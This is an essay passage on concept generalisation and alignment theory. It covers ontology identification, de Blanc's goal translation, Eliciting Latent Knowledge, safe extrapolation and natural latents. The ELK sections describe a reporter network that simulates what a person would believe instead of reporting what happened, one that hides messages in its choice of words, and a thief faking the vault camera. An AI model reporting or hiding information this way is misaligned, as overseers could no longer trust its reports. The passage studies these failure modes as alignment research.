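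*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report, after each digit of a binary string, whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer varied in size. It contained two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. Formal verification offers a stricter standard for predictions beyond the tests. A proof that the network's outputs are right would hold regardless of which circuit people used to explain them.

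### A finite machine and an infinite rule

Every real network accepts only finitely many inputs. One with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input limit of 1,000 tokens accepts about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Leaving aside randomness, a finite table could in principle record the network's output for every input. A claim that the network computes addition on all the natural numbers must therefore be about an idealised version of the network.

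The obvious idealisation removes the limit on input length and changes nothing else. This is not well defined for networks that learn a separate list of numbers for each input position, because they have none for positions beyond the limit, so Huang and colleagues had to invent the Limit Transformer, which handles inputs of every length but which nobody trains or runs. Where the idealisation is well defined, it can still give the wrong answer. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, so even a network that adds perfectly within its limits would not be computing addition if idealised this way.

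*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews proofs that transformers can carry out any computation a program can, if they can write unlimited intermediate steps as working memory and their precision grows slowly with the length of the text. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that transformers that write out their steps can have the same computational power and still generalise to longer texts, though this again assumes an ideal learner.

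When a system has outside memory, its finite part can be very small. A machine can do long addition by reading one column at a time from the right and storing whether it is carrying a 1. It has two states and there are 100 possible pairs of digits, so a table of 200 entries describes everything it does. We can check all 200, and a short proof by induction then shows that the machine adds numbers of any length, provided it always has room to write. Someone who doubts that "finitely many" has a definite meaning can still ask what "any length" covers.

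Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution comes close to this arrangement, since it can write programs that add any numbers that fit in the computer's memory. Giving such a program more memory is less problematic than enlarging the brain in Kripke's argument, because the program's instructions stay the same.

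## Whether a description of the world fixes which things are meant

People agree on what makes a sum correct, even for numbers nobody has added, but the meanings of words for physical things are less settled. Infinitely many different scenes could contain a diamond, and people can readily say whether one is present in only some of them. A system that guards diamonds also relies on its own description of the world, which might not include the concept of a diamond.

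### Two rules for "diamond"

Suppose people label 1,000 scenes according to whether they contain a diamond, and a network learns from the labels. It describes each scene with two continuous fields, which give the density of mass and the density of positive charge at every point in the room. The nucleus of an atom is a tiny peak in both fields. In a diamond, nearly all the nuclei are carbon, which has six protons, and each has four others as its nearest neighbours. The network could learn either of these rules:

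- *Rule A.* A diamond is a region where nearly every peak has the charge of six protons and four nearest neighbours.
- *Rule B.* A diamond is a region that meets rule A and has a density between 3.4 and 3.6 grams per cubic centimetre.

Ordinary diamond has a density of about 3.5, so the rules agree on every labelled scene if all the stones are ordinary. A stone of carbon-14 has the same charges and arrangement, but its nuclei have two more neutrons than those of common carbon, so its density is about 4.1. It is a diamond by rule A but not by rule B. The labels don't determine which rule is right, and the people who supplied them may never have considered such a stone.

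A fine enough grid can replace a continuous field, so continuity is not the source of this problem. For example, if the temperature along a line across a ten-metre room never changes by more than 5 degrees per metre, we can divide the line into 1,000 one-centimetre cells and give each cell the temperature at its midpoint, rounded to the nearest hundredth of a degree. Every point is within half a centimetre of its cell's midpoint, so the two temperatures differ by at most 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 degrees. Rounding adds at most 0.005, so the grid and the field never differ by more than 0.03 degrees.

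A thermometer shows finitely many digits, and people make finitely many measurements, so with small enough cells the field and the grid predict the same display every time, unless a temperature lies exactly on the border between two readings. Predictions about later times may need a much finer grid, because small differences can grow. But a fine enough grid still works over any fixed period if later temperatures depend continuously on earlier ones under the laws, and if we can approximate those laws on a grid.

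The two descriptions have very different structures, since the line has uncountably many points and the grid has 1,000 cells. We could never determine from measurements like these which is correct. But an operator who wants to keep every point below 30 degrees doesn't need to know, because keeping every cell below 29.97 is enough. We face the same question about the carbon-14 stone whichever description we use.

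### When the description changes

In this field, an ontology is the set of objects and properties that a description of the world uses. The ontology identification problem is how to keep a goal referring to the same things when a system's ontology changes, or when nobody knows how the system represents those things. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats the name as an umbrella term for several problems of differing difficulty.

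The standard example, from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its designers might not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of. Even if they did, they might not know which parts of the agent's description of its surroundings refer to diamonds.

AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, faces an extreme form of the second difficulty. It considers every program that could be producing its sensory inputs. The programs that best predict its webcam images presumably represent the world somehow, but no general rule extracts the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would only encourage it to put pictures in front of the webcam.

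Arbital then considers an agent that can only entertain hypotheses in which the world is made of classical atoms, and that measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the simplest hypothesis left to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. This hypothesis fits the experiments, but the agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains the computer, and its goal would no longer concern any diamond we could point to.

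A chemist who learns about nuclei decides that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keeps using the concept. According to Arbital, no known formula would make an agent do the same. Any such formula would also have to handle new borderline cases. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. People face a similar question when they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Facts about brains alone don't determine how much we should care about chimpanzees. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them in its new description of the world.

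A critic who commented on the page called the problem an artefact of the toy example, arguing that nobody should write a goal directly into a fixed description of the world. The critic said that a system that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method under a new physics, and its beliefs about programmers would probably adjust automatically. This is persuasive for the move from atoms to nuclei, since people could still identify diamonds after making it. It doesn't settle the carbon-14 case, because two learners could adjust smoothly and still extend the word in different ways.

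### Carrying a goal across

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) offers one of the few worked-out methods. Defining the goal in terms of sensory inputs would have avoided the problem, because these keep their form when the ontology changes. De Blanc rejected this option because designers care about the world, not a signal the agent could manipulate.

His method is for descriptions with finitely many states. For each action x, a table T₀ˣ gives the old description's probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table A₀ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The new description has its own tables, T₁ˣ and A₁. We look for a map φ that assigns every new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that goes the other way. They should make these approximations as close as possible for every action:

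ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀

The first line means that translating a new state into old terms, predicting with the old laws and translating back should give roughly what the new laws predict. The second means that the sensor readings should be similar. We score each pair of maps using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between probability distributions. Once we have φ, the value of a new state is the average value of the old states φ maps it to.

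In the example that de Blanc tested, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. The search for a good map got stuck in several different places, and the best result of ten runs was:

| New cell, from the left | Old cell |
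|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The goal of standing in old cell 4 becomes the goal of standing in new cell 5, as we would hope. But suppose the goal had been old cell 3. The same map gives new cell 4 a value of 1 and new cell 3 a value of about a half, so the agent would stand in new cell 4. That is right if the designer meant "next to the right-hand end" but not if she meant "third from the left". These were the same cell in the old corridor, so the agent could not have worked out from the old description which she meant.

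De Blanc's method keeps the sensor readings and the actions fixed, so a reinterpretation like the exchange of Tibbles and Rex at least can't swap them. He calls the method ad hoc, notes that it is impractical for large descriptions, and leaves open how to handle continuous ones. A grid would make continuous descriptions finite, but a room with 1,000 cells and 100 possible temperatures per cell has 10²⁰⁰⁰ states.

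### What is so, and what a person would believe

If translating the goal is too hard, we could ask the system questions instead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to understand. A network called the predictor predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed a perfect picture of it. Since the predictor can predict the faked picture, it presumably represents the tampering somewhere, and a second network, the reporter, should report this to the owner.

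The predictor might record what is at each position in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the diamond in the predictor's record and answers in the owner's terms. But the reporter could also be a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

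To train the reporter, people label scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Both reporters answer all of these correctly, so they get the same score. Their answers differ when a trick is good enough to fool a person. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it can reproduce the mistakes. It is also a natural result of training, since the labels come from the human beliefs it models. This makes it a more serious rival than quus, which nobody would expect training to produce.

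This problem remains even if the person and the system describe the world in the same way. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, assume that they share all their variables and that questions refer to them unambiguously. They model an evaluator who rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and they prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training simulates the evaluator.
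- If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes in some other conditions, and training has no preference among systems that do as well as possible, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

For example, an engineer may label simple programs as correct or incorrect without a mistake and still miss a subtle bug in a harder one. The second result assumes that training has no inductive bias. Real training has one, so the theorem does not establish how often it produces a simulator. It does show that perfect labels are not enough without a bias towards honesty.

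According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest in early 2022 attracted 197 proposals for supplying one, of which 32 won prizes. One winning idea was to require the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a picture of the diamond, taking 1 second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The world has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers. A human simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well, and we could penalise reporters for such switches.

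It is hard to decide which changes are small. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but can make it describe a very different world. A direct translator's output would then have to change suddenly. Whether the translator is continuous therefore depends on how the world is described, and people can't assume that a predictor's own description makes it so.

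Other proposals had similar problems. A reward for telling apart worlds that look alike on camera favours direct translators, but it also favours a reporter that picks at random among the worlds consistent with the video. A reward for information that helps another AI system favours a reporter that hides messages in its choice of words. The Alignment Research Center looks for strategies that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible. These counterexamples don't show that the proposals would fail with a typical network.

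### Would safe extrapolation prove too much?

Another argument from 2022 aims to show that no automatic method can safely extend a human concept from a limited set of labelled cases. It assumes such a method exists and draws out the consequences:

1. Start with a set of easy cases, which people can label without mistakes. The method takes a network and labelled easy cases, and produces a reporter with two guarantees. It never answers "yes" wrongly, and it answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.
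2. Every such "yes" is correct, so we can add the new cases to the easy set.
3. We apply the method again to the larger set, with a new network if necessary. If it never fails, it can stop only when no unlabelled case with the answer "yes" is left.

The second half of the argument is that labels recording only plain facts can't provide this much. For instance, the organisers of a paragliding event separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and then a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. The organisers could have adjusted their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose according to what the categories were for. A method that extended every concept to every case would have to make such choices the way people would want, although no label contained any information about what people want. The argument's proponents conclude that the two guarantees can't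 be had together, but admit they have no formal proof.

Critics found several gaps, one of which is that the method could improve forever without getting very far. Suppose the task is to recognise Hungarian essays about astrology, and the easy set contains only essays below a certain length. In each round, the method could learn to handle essays with one more blank space at the end. It would then learn only to ignore blank spaces, no matter how many rounds it ran.

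Several critics replied that repetition can't create information. If the initial labels and assumptions support a conclusion, one good inference can reach it, and if they don't, more rounds won't help. The proponents agreed, but thought it was unclear how much information the initial labels contain. Mistakes can also accumulate. If each round has an independent 0.1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance that 1,000 rounds add none is about 37%.

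The most damaging objection is that the two halves of the argument rely on different sets of cases. The first half requires every case to have a definite answer, because otherwise "never wrongly" makes no sense. The second half relies on cases like the foreign pilot, where the answer depends on how we decide to extend the concept. If we exclude those cases, the method never has to decide them, and the surprising conclusion no longer follows. Critics added that a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and that a planner could keep to plans with a clear "yes".

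The proponents answered that recognising an ambiguous case also requires knowing what people value. Surgery that turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, would leave each organ looking healthy, but the dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would be harmless. A cautious reporter could refuse to answer in both cases with little loss. But it can't refuse whenever a scene differs from the labelled ones, since every new scene differs in some way. It needs an inductive bias about which differences matter, and the argument does not rule out a network that has a good one.

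### Concepts that two learners must share

Some alignment researchers expect different learners to arrive at much the same concepts because the world favours certain ways of dividing it up. This idea, called natural abstraction, resembles Lewis's view that some meanings are more eligible than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned part of natural abstraction into a theorem. A latent is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

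Let Alice and Bob be two learners, each with a latent that connects two observations, X₁ and X₂. The theorem has two conditions:

- *Agreement.* Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation.* Each latent accounts for the whole connection between the observations. For someone who knows the latent's value, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.

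Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers also meets a third condition:

- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone determines the value of her latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. These two conditions are enough for Bob's latent to determine Alice's. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix the value of Bob's latent, so anything we compute from X₁ is independent of anything we compute from X₂. By redundancy, we can compute Alice's latent from either one and get the same result, so her latent is independent of itself. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Alice's latent has only one possible value given Bob's.

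Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because it trivially meets the mediation condition. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob could use, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂. When both learners have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two carry the same information.

Temperature is the main example. Two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and apart from that their molecules are nearly independent. The exact temperature doesn't satisfy the redundancy condition, because one portion doesn't determine every decimal place, but temperature rounded to a suitable precision nearly satisfies it.

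Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds with small errors, and work out an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

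Not every pair of observations has a natural latent. Suppose two detectors each show "on" or "off" and agree 90% of the time, but all four combinations sometimes occur. Any quantity we could read off either detector alone would have to be the same for all four combinations, and a constant can't explain why the detectors usually agree. The detectors therefore have no exact natural latent.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about both observations, which finite data can't guarantee. In the vault, a predictor that predicts a trick the owner can't imagine may not match the owner's predictions. If their predictions do match, and the diamond's location is a natural latent, the theorem implies that a direct translation exists. It doesn't show how to find the translation, or give any reason to expect training to favor it over a human simulator.

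As evidence that concepts converge, Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that networks contain structures people can interpret. They also cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different modern networks largely share internal representations. This evidence fits the theorem but does not test its conditions, and they do not measure whether any trained network has natural latents.

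A word's meaning may remain open even when the conditions hold. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves of a stone, and suppose both learners know that a few diamonds are carbon-14. Each half shows how the atoms are arranged and which kind of carbon they are. A natural latent has to include both facts, because the halves match in both. Rules A and B are each functions of this latent, so any learner that meets the conditions can express either rule, and the theorem doesn't determine which one people mean by "diamond". Wentworth and Lorell accept that people still have to do the hard work of matching words to latents.

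If instead both learners assign carbon-14 stones a probability of zero, the theorem treats the two rules as the same concept, because its guarantee covers only cases the learners consider possible. It therefore implies nothing about what either learner will call its first carbon-14 stone.
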